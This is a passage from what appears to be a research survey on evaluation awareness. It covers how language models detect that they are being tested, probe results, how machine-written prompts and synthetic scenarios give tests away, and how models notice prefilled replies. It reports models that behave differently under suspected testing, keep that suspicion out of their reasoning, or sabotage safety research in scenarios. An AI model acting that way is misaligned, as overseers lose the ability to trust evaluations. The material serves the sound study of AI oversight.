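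Hsu and Arnesen's figures show how much false alarms matter. A model near the middle of both their ranges would voice suspicion in 70% of tests and 14% of real sessions. If 1 context in 100 is a test, as in the earlier illustration, then among 10,000 contexts the model would voice suspicion in 70 of the 100 tests and 1,386 of the 9,900 real sessions. About 95% of its suspicions would be wrong. If its false-alarm rate were 0.76%, as in the ordinary coding traffic, about half would be wrong.

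These false-alarm rates may differ because Hsu and Arnesen looked for real sessions that resembled a safety test, and sessions in which a model runs into a warning probably look more suspicious than ordinary bug fixes. The two studies also used different models and may have counted different remarks. But if the resemblance to a test is the cause, models raise false alarms most often in the real situations that matter most for safety.

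False alarms can also make an agent's behaviour in deployment more like its behaviour in tests. An agent that behaves better whenever it suspects a test will also behave better in real sessions it mistakes for tests. A developer can't rely on this, because the agent would still misbehave in the real sessions it recognises as real.

Judges mistake real use for tests far more often when asked to look for tests. In the experiment with six writers and six judges, real coding sessions scored about 0.51 on average. Part of the difference must come from the question itself, so the results of prompted classification are weak evidence of how often a model becomes suspicious on its own.

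### Probes for evaluation awareness

A probe uses a model's activations, so it doesn't require asking the model anything. Nguyen and colleagues built probes for the chat model Llama-3.3-70B from pairs of texts, one of which indicated a test while the other didn't. At each layer, the probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829 on questions about whether a text came from testing or deployment. The probe that generalised best to other datasets scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. These results are slightly inflated because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers using the same questions.

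They then applied the second probe to prompts from four collections meant to reveal deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one collection as tests, 81% in another, 94% in a collection about deliberate underperformance and 100% in one about insider trading. For the last two collections, another model had scripted conversations in which an assistant was honest or deceptive. The high shares might be due to the scripting or to the unusual scenarios, and the probe's results don't distinguish between these causes.

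Devbunova asked whether such probes detect tests or only their format. Most benchmark prompts, unlike most real ones, have a rigid format, such as four options labelled A to D. She trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, then rewrote real requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests. It classified none of the conversational prompts from a test dataset as tests, so it had learned to recognise the format.

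A second probe, trained on both formats in both contexts, misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted real requests and recognised all the conversational test prompts. This suggests that the activations contain information about more than format. But Devbunova tested this probe on further prompts from the same four sets, and all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues, so the probe could have learned features peculiar to those dialogues. Neither probe classified any of the harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as tests.

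Models that answer in words have the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people on the same kind of transcript. No model scored above 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, in which format and purpose vary independently. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly below chance.

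### Size and training

Larger open models separate tests from deployment more clearly, though studies disagree about how much size matters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, and reported that the probes' performance follows a power law in model size. Nayan and colleagues used the models' answers instead and found a weaker trend, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance.

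Post-training made a bigger difference. Within a model family, the versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than the base versions. Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably raise its score. The probes may partly measure how well a model represents formats, which could also improve with size.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed two Olmo 3 models through training. Probes could already separate user requests from benchmark prompts in the base versions, though at that stage they may have detected only a difference between kinds of text. Training on examples of good answers made the separation clearer. After that, the direction separating the two groups hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages, where 1 means identical directions.

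Outputs from later versions of the models also mentioned tests more often. For Olmo-3-32B, the share of outputs with even a weak sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. That is still very low, given that every prompt came from an honesty test.

### When the reasoning is silent

A model that doesn't mention a test may not have considered the possibility, may have rejected it, or may have suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without a chain of thought voiced awareness of being tested less than 1% of the time, though they didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware. Such a model has little room to express a suspicion, so its silence is almost uninformative.

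A reasoning model might not mention that it suspects a test for other reasons. OpenAI found that Astra could control what appears in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In work with Apollo Research on metagaming, OpenAI also warned that such reasoning may not stay legible during training. If a model mentions less often that it is being tested, this could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model has stopped writing down its suspicions.

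Anthropic compared the two kinds of evidence for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its researchers checked the model's reasoning and also examined its activations for signs that it suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, gives the results for individual turns in simulated conversations:

| What the turn showed | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
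| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

The activations showed clear awareness in 6.8% of all turns, and in 6.6% of the turns in which the model said nothing about a test. Knowing that the model was silent therefore lowers the probability of internal awareness by only about 0.2 percentage points. Reading activations is also fallible. The model voiced awareness in 1.1% of all turns, but turns in which it voiced awareness and the activations also showed clear signs of it made up only 0.3% of the total.

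In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says that the models don't always put it into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A 6 requires evidence that awareness shaped a concrete choice, and a transcript in which the model recognised the test but carried on regardless gets at most a 5. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% may therefore leave out many cases of recognition, and it doesn't measure whether the choices became better or worse.

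Results from open models give less reason to trust activations as a substitute for a model's written output. Heidari and colleagues used probes to test six open models, and at each model's best layer the probe separated tests from user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the output would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Because the outputs so rarely mentioned a test, even a good probe would have struggled to predict when they did.

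The probe may also measure something other than what leads a model to say it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared several measures across open models, including how well the models detect tests and how much their behaviour changes with the framing of a request. Only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise treats evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena.

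*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses this by adding probes trained on the moment just before a model voices awareness. It distinguishes remarks that a question looks like a test question from remarks that somebody intends to evaluate the model, and its training data contains about nine times as many examples of the first kind. A model can make the first kind of remark about a student's homework. The second kind is more relevant when a model reads a customer complaint it wrote itself, where it might suspect that somebody invented the customer to see what it would do.

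## What reveals a synthetic test: its wording or its scenario

A coding agent that reads a customer's complaint may notice that a language model wrote it. It may also notice that the complaint describes an improbable emergency, or that the customer's messages lead step by step towards a temptation. Either the wording or the scenario could make the agent suspect a test, but a researcher who gets the simulated customer to write like a person removes only the clues in the wording.

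### How strongly machine wording points to a test

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a single cue. If $T$ stands for a test, $R$ for real use and $m$ for a machine-written prompt, then

$$\frac{P(T\mid m)}{P(R\mid m)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(m\mid T)}{P(m\mid R)}$$

Suppose, as before, that 1 context in 100 is a test and that 90% of tests have machine-written prompts. If 5% of real prompts are also machine-written, the last factor is 18. A machine-written prompt then raises the odds of a test from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. If 45% of real prompts are machine-written, the factor is 2 and the probability rises to only about 2%. Even a model that detected machine writing perfectly would then learn very little about whether it was in a test.

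The relevant share is how much of the real text of that kind is written by models. If models write only 2% of real complaints from upset customers, the factor is 45, and learning that a complaint is machine-written raises the probability that it is a test to about 31%.

A model could learn more from recognising its own style than from recognising machine text in general. Suppose the model under test wrote 90% of the test prompts, and people used it to write 1% of real prompts, a fifth of the original 5%. If it reliably recognised its own prompts, it would then put the probability of a test at 48% instead of 15%. But the experiments on self-recognition give little reason to expect it to be that reliable, and the more popular a model is, the more often its style appears in real messages. The 1% starting probability of a test is also a guess, and a model that has spent much of its training on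 artificial tasks might start with a far higher one.

### Who writes the input that models receive

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how many real prompts AI has written or polished. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. They had only metadata, such as token counts and whether a request involved tools, so they couldn't tell who had written the prompts.

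Much of the traffic on OpenRouter no longer comes directly from people. According to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, agents there use nearly five times as many tokens as human users, and their use has grown about fourteenfold since February 2026. More than 85% of those tokens are cached prompts, earlier context that the agent sends again at each step. A single file, possibly written by a person, can therefore be counted dozens of times.

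Logs from coding agents are more detailed. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. On average, user messages triggered 8.9 model calls per session and tool outputs triggered 73.6. The medians were 1 and 15. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls from almost 18,000 sessions. Tool output isn't always written by a model, since ordinary programs produce error logs and people wrote many of the files an agent opens. But in a repository where agents do much of the work, a good deal of it will be.

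Some agents also receive their instructions from other agents. *Codified Context* (2026) followed one software project over 70 days and counted 2,801 prompts by people and 1,197 invocations of agents. If every invocation carried one request written by another agent, agents wrote about 30% of all requests. This is a rough figure from a single project with an unusually elaborate agent setup, and records of agents calling other agents covered only 31 of the 70 days.

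Even standard collections of human conversation contain automated messages. Researchers often use WildChat, a set of conversations between users and a chatbot, as an example of real use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large groups of nearly identical prompts in it, sent by bots that generate images or label data, and kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. Similarly, Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions because it assumed that real messages always come from a person, which mislabels traffic such as emails that a program sends to a model for sorting.

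People also paste web pages into their prompts, and agents retrieve them. Pew Research Center ran a detector on almost half a million English-language pages for *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that 10% of 10,000 pages sampled in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

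A coding agent's real input is probably closer to the example's 45% than to its 5%, so machine wording should be only weak evidence of a test. The 5% may be closer for a private person's message to a chatbot, but both estimates are guesses.

### Changing the wording but not the request

Devbunova has some evidence that machine wording alone doesn't make a real request look more like a test to a model. Besides turning real requests into benchmark questions, she had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a formal, academic tone without changing their format. Her first probe classified almost none of the formal versions as tests. But that probe responded mainly to format, so this result is weak evidence about how the model itself responds to wording.

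Machine rewriting can make a test look more like real use. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated how much each token in a prompt pushed a model towards answering "evaluation" or "deployment", and built a dictionary of wordings that had either effect. A language model then edited 200 prompts that the six models had confidently classified as evaluations, replacing wordings that suggested evaluation with equivalents that suggested deployment.

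On average, this editing alone reversed 48.2% of the classifications. It worked better on the three smallest models (54%) than on the three larger ones (42.5%). Changing the models' activations along a direction related to evaluation awareness reversed 27.0%, and doing both reversed about 70.5%. A model had written every edited prompt, so machine authorship alone didn't determine how these small models classified the prompts. However, the editor had a list of wordings chosen to influence the models, and an ordinary paraphrase might have reversed far fewer classifications.

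Singh and Chaudhary also asked the models to explain their classifications, and had a larger model sort the explanations. In models under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations cited the task's format or synthetic inputs such as mock websites and oversimplified variable names. In models of around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, while about 35% cited a benchmark the model remembered or an inference about why somebody would ask such a thing. If this trend continues in much larger models, rewording will help less. But explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and larger models may simply be better at producing sophisticated ones.

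*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* used a probe to score how realistic prompts seemed to a model, then rewrote them without changing their meaning. On 371 role-playing scenarios, the rewriting raised the average score by 30%. Wording clearly affects measures like this, but the effect seems to come from wording that resembles an exam, and a machine can write both exam-like prompts and casual requests.

### Realistic messages in unrealistic audits

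In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether human-sounding messages make a whole audit more convincing. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model, briefly describe each opening message from many WildChat conversations. They then trained base models to turn a description back into the original message. In one example, the description mentions a user who wants educational discussion questions in a non-English language about a culturally specific topic, and the original message begins "Make questions in tagalog about padrino system".

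The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 of these pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. They gave a third base model, Llama 3.1 405B, a long list of example pairs in its context instead of training it further. For comparison, Haiku 4.5 wrote messages from the same descriptions, with and without examples. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.5 each generated message beside the original and asked it to pick the real one.

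On 100 messages held back from training, all three base models fooled Opus much more often than Haiku did, even when Haiku had examples to imitate. This fits the finding that post-training gives chat models much of their recognisable style, though Haiku differs from the other models in ways besides post-training. The trained models also followed the descriptions more closely than Llama 405B. All three did worse on 45 descriptions of one researcher's requests to a coding agent, which were unlike the chats they had learned from. DeepSeek did best on these and Llama 405B did poorly, but the margins of error were wide.

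Next, the researchers gave Petri's auditor the Llama 405B generator as a tool. The auditor could describe a message, receive several versions and send one to the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor and Claude Sonnet 4 the target, in five scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers ran each scenario ten times, with up to 30 turns per run. They compared the results with those from standard Petri, Petri with a realism filter, and Petri with a file of WildChat messages to draw on.

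Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge. In each comparison, it was given an audit and a real conversation and had to identify the test. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose wrongly, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. The researchers selected 25 real conversations from WildChat in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation, to match the subject of the audits.

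With the generator, the average win rate for the first user message rose from 23% to 47%, close to a perfect imitation. The win rate for whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. When the judge correctly identified an audit, it often cited a harmful or sensitive subject, a tidy narrative, or an unrealistic user, such as someone in a crisis who writes coherent, detailed prose throughout. The generator reduced mentions of unrealistic users from 21% to 7%, but the judge still often cited the other two features.

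The researchers also checked the cases in which the judge mistook a real conversation for the audit. In these cases the judge still often cited the harmful subject, but rarely the narrative or the user's behaviour. A tidy narrative is therefore a more specific sign of a test than a harmful subject. It is probably also easier to fix, because an auditor can plan a less orderly conversation but can't test for harm without a harmful subject.

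This result shows that better wording was not enough to disguise these audits. Wording may still have an effect, because removing one cue barely changes the verdict of a judge that has other strong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit's wording favours a test by 18 to 1 and its plot by 50 to 1, and that the two cues are independent. A judge that starts from even odds would be 99.9% sure with both cues and 98% sure from the plot alone, so natural wording would hardly change its choices. But a target that starts from a 1% probability of a test would go from 90% sure with both cues to 34% from the plot alone. A side-by-side comparison can thus hide an improvement that would make the target much less sure it is being tested.

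The experiment also covered only sycophancy, in conversations long enough for a plot to develop. A single-message test has fewer cues besides its wording, so the wording may matter more.

The researchers also briefly tried adversarial training, in which two models improve by competing. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote user messages, and another learned to tell them from real ones. The first copy earned a higher reward when the second rated its messages as more likely to be real. The training was unstable and never converged. The researchers dropped it because their other generators already seemed good enough and the wording of prompts no longer looked like the main obstacle. They thought the method could plausibly work with much more effort, so its failure is weak evidence against it.

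### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. Task-driven awareness comes from the request itself, such as a request to weaken another model's safeguards. Environment-driven awareness comes from unconvincing surroundings, such as a tool that offers exactly the opportunity a saboteur would need.

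They tested Claude models and GPT-5 as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Petri's auditor had often invented suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking outputs, so Souly and colleagues built a more realistic simulation on top of it. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and copied its tools and its way of managing context. To separate the two causes, they also had a language model summarise their institute's own Claude Code sessions as tasks, and ran those tasks again in the simulation:

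| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions | Ordinary | Real |
| Repeated sessions | The same ordinary tasks | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Research with opportunities for sabotage | Simulated |

Three Claude models then compared transcripts in pairs and chose the one more likely to come from an evaluation. When they compared real sessions with repeated ones, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 62%, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. So when the tasks were ordinary, the simulated environment did little to help the models identify the test. All the models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than the real sessions, often explaining that the situations were sensitive and high-stakes.

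Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and tools in every scenario and was also one of the targets. When it was the target, it read simulated messages and tool outputs that it had written itself, yet it couldn't reliably tell the repeated sessions from real ones. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can fail to notice a self-written context when the task is ordinary.

The evidence has limits. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assistant's replies in all the real sessions, so when it was the judge, both the real and the repeated sessions contained its own style. When an Opus model was the judge, Sonnet had written the replies in the real sessions and the Opus model had written them in the repeated ones. Opus 4.5 may have used that difference to reach 62%. Sonnet 4.5 also dates from 2025, and newer models recognise machine-written text much better.

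The models' unprompted remarks also suggest that the task reveals the test. Across the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These remarks were more common when the research concerned safety, for example reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, than when it concerned mathematics or better software tests. The same simulation produced both kinds of scenario, so the subject matter is the more likely cause. For some comparisons, Souly and colleagues counted only the last version of each conversation, which gives lower rates partly because the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again when the target voices suspicion.

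Souly and colleagues think that some task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, since models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in real use. They add that this matters less if the same tasks would also arouse suspicion in deployment, because the test would then still represent real behaviour. Safety research meets this condition at least partly, since OpenAI's staff first noticed GPT-6 Astra's poor work while using it for real safety research. If no model has yet received a task in real use, the test cannot be compared with real behaviour.

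### The cues that models name

Researchers can also ask models which cues reveal a test. Ivanov compiled the largest taxonomy of these cues, using the system prompt and first user message of 976 transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection. DeepSeek R1 answered each prompt and then explained what it thought the user's real motive was. Asking about the motive avoids the word "evaluation", which might itself suggest a test.

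Whenever R1 concluded that the user was testing it, Ivanov kept its explanation. GPT-4.1 shortened the explanations, and an algorithm grouped them by meaning into 200 clusters and then into 15. Two of the 15 were about the question itself, because R1 sometimes took a request to guess somebody's motive as a sign of a test. The remaining 13 fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Cues |
|---|---|
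| Values | Moral dilemmas; bias and stereotypes; neutrality on sensitive subjects |
| Security | Probing of boundaries and vulnerabilities; adversarial prompts; hacking and reverse engineering |
| Skills | Programming exercises; analysis in many steps with tools; academic and cultural research |
| Instructions | Explicitly structured tasks; complex or conflicting constraints; artificial constraints; formal task assignments |

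Most of the 13 concern what the user wants, a few concern how the instructions are organised, and none concerns machine-written prose. This is only moderate evidence that the scenario matters more than the wording. Half the prompts came from published benchmarks, which differ from real requests in many ways that are more obvious than authorship. A rarer cue could also have disappeared when the algorithm merged 200 clusters into 15.

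Some differences between real and synthetic prompts involve both wording and scenario. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) contains a guide to judging whether a message came from a real person. Real messages tend to have a practical goal and leave out context the reader needs, and they may contain typos or begin in lower case. Synthetic ones are often unusually complete and balanced, like a textbook exercise. A generator can easily add typos, but leaving out the right information is harder because an auditor usually has to give the target enough context to misbehave.

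Whether a model calls a prompt an evaluation depends on how researchers ask. When Ivanov asked five models directly, most labelled the majority of real prompts as evaluations too. The models also judged many prompts differently when asked a yes-or-no question than when asked for a probability, though the two requests were worded almost alike. Agreement between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

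### Varying only the author

Most of this evidence comes from judges that read completed transcripts. A judge is asked to look for a test, and in a side-by-side comparison it is told that one of the two transcripts comes from one. A target has to recognise unprompted that it may be in a test, using only what it has read so far. Being asked may matter more than whether the model is a participant or an outside reader. When Ivanov had two models classify prompts in both roles, switching roles changed their verdicts about as much as rerunning the same test did. But the models were asked about evaluation in both roles, so this comparison does not show whether a participant would recognise a test unprompted.

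No published study appears to have varied only the author of a test context, comparing contexts written by the target, a closely related model and an unrelated one. Li and colleagues came close when they varied who wrote and who judged real coding sessions, but there the models had written the assistant's side. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) kept the task and other conditions the same for GPT-OSS-20B and varied the framing. One version asked the model to "show your work", and the other tersely asked for an answer. This isolates the effect of test-like wording but not of authorship, since any model could write either version.

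The missing experiment would begin with a fixed account of a scenario, including every fact the customer mentions and the order in which the facts appear. Several models and some people would each turn it into messages of the same length. Every model would then also be a target and receive all the versions, with nobody asking about tests. Researchers would record whether the target misbehaves, whether it mentions a test, and what a probe reads in its activations. For an outcome $Y$ with writer $w$ and target $t$, they could fit

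$$Y_{wt}=\mu+\alpha_w+\beta_t+\gamma\,S_{wt}+\delta\,F_{wt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_w$ is how suspicious a writer's text looks to every reader, and $\beta_t$ is how readily a target becomes suspicious. $S_{wt}$ is 1 if the writer and the target are the same model and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient $\gamma$ would measure the effect of reading one's own writing. $F_{wt}$ is 1 if they are different models from the same laboratory and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ would measure the effect of reading text by another model from that laboratory. If $\gamma$ were near zero and the models' $\alpha_w$ were well above the human writers', having people write the tests would help, but having another model write them would not.

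The result would be more useful if the scenarios included ordinary tasks as well as dangerous ones, because a dangerous subject may arouse so much suspicion by itself that the wording can't add to it. Each model should also invent the scenarios for a separate set of tests, as well as write them. Desai and colleagues found that models can recognise machine-made ideas even in prose that people wrote, so using only scenarios with facts fixed in advance would leave out some of the clues in a self-written test.

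The experiment would need about 680 independent contexts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in how often a target mentions a test, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same scenarios in every group would reduce that number. Models can write most of the text cheaply, so the human versions would account for most of the cost.

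## Conversation histories the model did not write

Test conversations often include earlier replies that the model supposedly wrote. For example, a researcher can test whether a coding agent would finish installing a backdoor by writing a history in which the agent has already started, and letting it continue. Text that someone else puts in the model's turn is called a prefill, and a model's ability to notice it is called prefill awareness.

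An agent has reason to suspect that a conversation is invented if the customer's complaint is written in the agent's own style, or if the agent's earlier replies are not. If the agent wrote the whole conversation, its invented replies may therefore look more authentic than another model's would, while its invented customer messages may look less authentic.

Suppose that real users are all human, that real replies are all the model's own, and that in the test the model $M$ wrote the user message $u$ and some writer $W$ wrote the reply $a$. Together, the two texts add this much to the log odds of a test:

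$$\log\frac{p_M(u)}{p_H(u)}+\log\frac{p_W(a\mid u)}{p_M(a\mid u)}$$

The first term is the earlier log-likelihood ratio, which is positive on average for messages by $M$. The second term is zero only if $W$ writes exactly what $M$ would have replied at that point. Choosing $M$ as the writer doesn't guarantee this, because a model inventing a reply for a test may write something it would never have said in the conversation itself. Text is on-policy if the model produces it in the situation at hand and off-policy otherwise, even if the same model wrote it.

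### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how models react to text they did not write when it is placed in their own turn. They started with harmless subjects, because a model that breaks off a plan to take over the world may be objecting to the plan rather than noticing that it did not write it. Their 1,527 questions offered choices such as a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

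They then inserted text that argued for one of the options. This text was reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by the user asking for a final choice. In the main experiment, the model under test had written this text itself, on request.

A model resists an insertion if its final answer departs from the option the insertion favoured. It detects one if it answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether someone had tampered with its earlier text. It had to answer that question at once, without reasoning. When the insertions opposed its preferences, Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

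| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but went along | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus raised no false alarms on unaltered answers. Across all eight models in the experiment, detection and resistance were correlated at only 0.08.

In one case, the inserted reply praised the manicured lawn. Opus then chose the wildflower garden and treated the inserted reply as its own mistake, explaining that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". When asked about tampering, it said it had written all the text.

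The table greatly understates how well Opus can detect insertions. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. On complete earlier replies, its accuracy rose from near chance to around 70% with either reasoning or a detailed explanation of prefills. A system prompt that warned of insertions from the start raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45, but it also made Opus abandon 12% of its own earlier replies, up from 1%. A question that didn't mention prefill attacks lowered detection for every kind of insertion. In an ordinary test nobody asks about insertions, so the table may still overstate what a model notices unprompted.

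Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus on the default question, detecting 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing. But when Wang and colleagues had the insertions rewritten in cute internet baby talk, Gemma's detection rate was 95.7%, compared with 1.0% for text in capitals with rows of exclamation marks. Gemma does react to style, but its threshold is very high.

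### Style and preference

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions without changing their arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, by 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to 34%. Rewording had little consistent effect on resistance.

By contrast, whether the insertion opposed the model's preference affected resistance more than detection. For Opus, opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 and the odds of detection by only 1.7. Some of that gap comes from how resistance is measured, since a model has nothing to resist when the insertion agrees with it. But Opus also resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate stayed flat. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on detection, where rewording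 made no difference and opposition multiplied the odds by 3.7.

Opus's explanations fit the idea that it looks for text it wouldn't have written. When it could reason about the question, it cited an unfamiliar voice for 77% of the openings and 69% of the earlier replies it detected. It also objected to claims of experiences it doesn't have, such as a taste for chewy sweets. For inserted reasoning, it nearly always cited the visible marker that opened the reasoning block. The marker can't be the whole explanation, because at least some of its untouched answers had the same marker and it flagged none of them in the main experiment.

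Opus itself wrote the insertions in the table, yet it still detected about a third of the first two kinds. Wang and colleagues then gave each model five of its own real answers to imitate while it wrote the insertions. Opus's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate on inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. Self-written replies can look authentic, but only if they resemble what the model really says in such conversations. A model that writes a whole test context at once, including its own side of the dialogue, has no real answers to imitate unless someone supplies them.

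Wang and colleagues did not insert anything into the user's turns, so they tested only half of the asymmetry. No experiment has yet tested the other half by varying only who wrote the user's messages.

### Comparing a word with an intention

A model might detect inserted text, even without clues from style, by checking it against what the model had been about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that it had been an accident.

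Lindsey repeated this with a vector representing "bread" added to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced word. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding a different word's vector, or adding the "bread" vector after the forced word, didn't have this effect. Rereading the text and judging whether "bread" was a sensible reply wouldn't produce this pattern, so the model must use activations from before its answer, which hold something like a prediction of what it will say.

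The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, across 50 pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the parts of a model that relate one position in the text to another, compare the output with the earlier prediction. He didn't identify these heads, and he stresses that this kind of introspection is unreliable.

If the same check works on longer text, it would help explain why imitation prevents detection. A reply modelled on real ones is close to what the model would have predicted, whereas a reply written to a specification isn't. A user's message gives the model less to check because it isn't presented as the model's own output. However, nobody has shown that a check on single words extends to a history of several thousand tokens, and Wang and colleagues didn't examine their models' internals.

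### Disowning a reply because it is harmful

Safety tests mostly insert harmful text, and a model may disown such a reply for reasons unrelated to authorship. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to begin their answers to harmful requests with compliant openings (prefills). They then asked the models Lindsey's question, whether they had meant to say that or it was an accident. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still said they had intended 25.3% of the answers.

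The fairly good detection rate suggested by the other three quarters partly reflects models recognising harm. Qwen3-14B claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers and about 87% of its natural ones. But when the inserted opening was harmless and merely off-topic, the Qwen models claimed the result about as often as their natural answers, so they had been recognising harm. The two Gemma models that could tell the conditions apart could still do so with harmless openings, so they were relying at least partly on something else.

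Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim also edited the weights of six models to remove the direction in their activations that drives refusals. The gap between natural and prefilled answers then shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero in every model. This suggests that the models' reports mostly reflected whether they would have refused. But removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in four of the six models, and in Qwen3-14B by about as much as removing the refusal direction did, so the evidence is not conclusive.

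The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, even when someone had. Training the models to answer the first question correctly didn't improve their answers to this one. It also made most of them more likely to comply with a harmful prefill.

Resistance and detection also diverged in Opus 4.5, but in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmless choices with questions about ethics and seeking power, the model's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. It called the inserted view its own mistake or a leading question, and almost never said that someone else had written it. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model recognised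 the test just because it backed out of a harmful plan.

### Histories of agents at work

The preference questions are short and artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tried material closer to real evaluations. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which agents copy their own weights, sabotage research or gain access to private data. They cut each transcript off during the misconduct and had various models take the next step. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. This could mean newer models are safer, or that they are better at noticing they didn't write the history.

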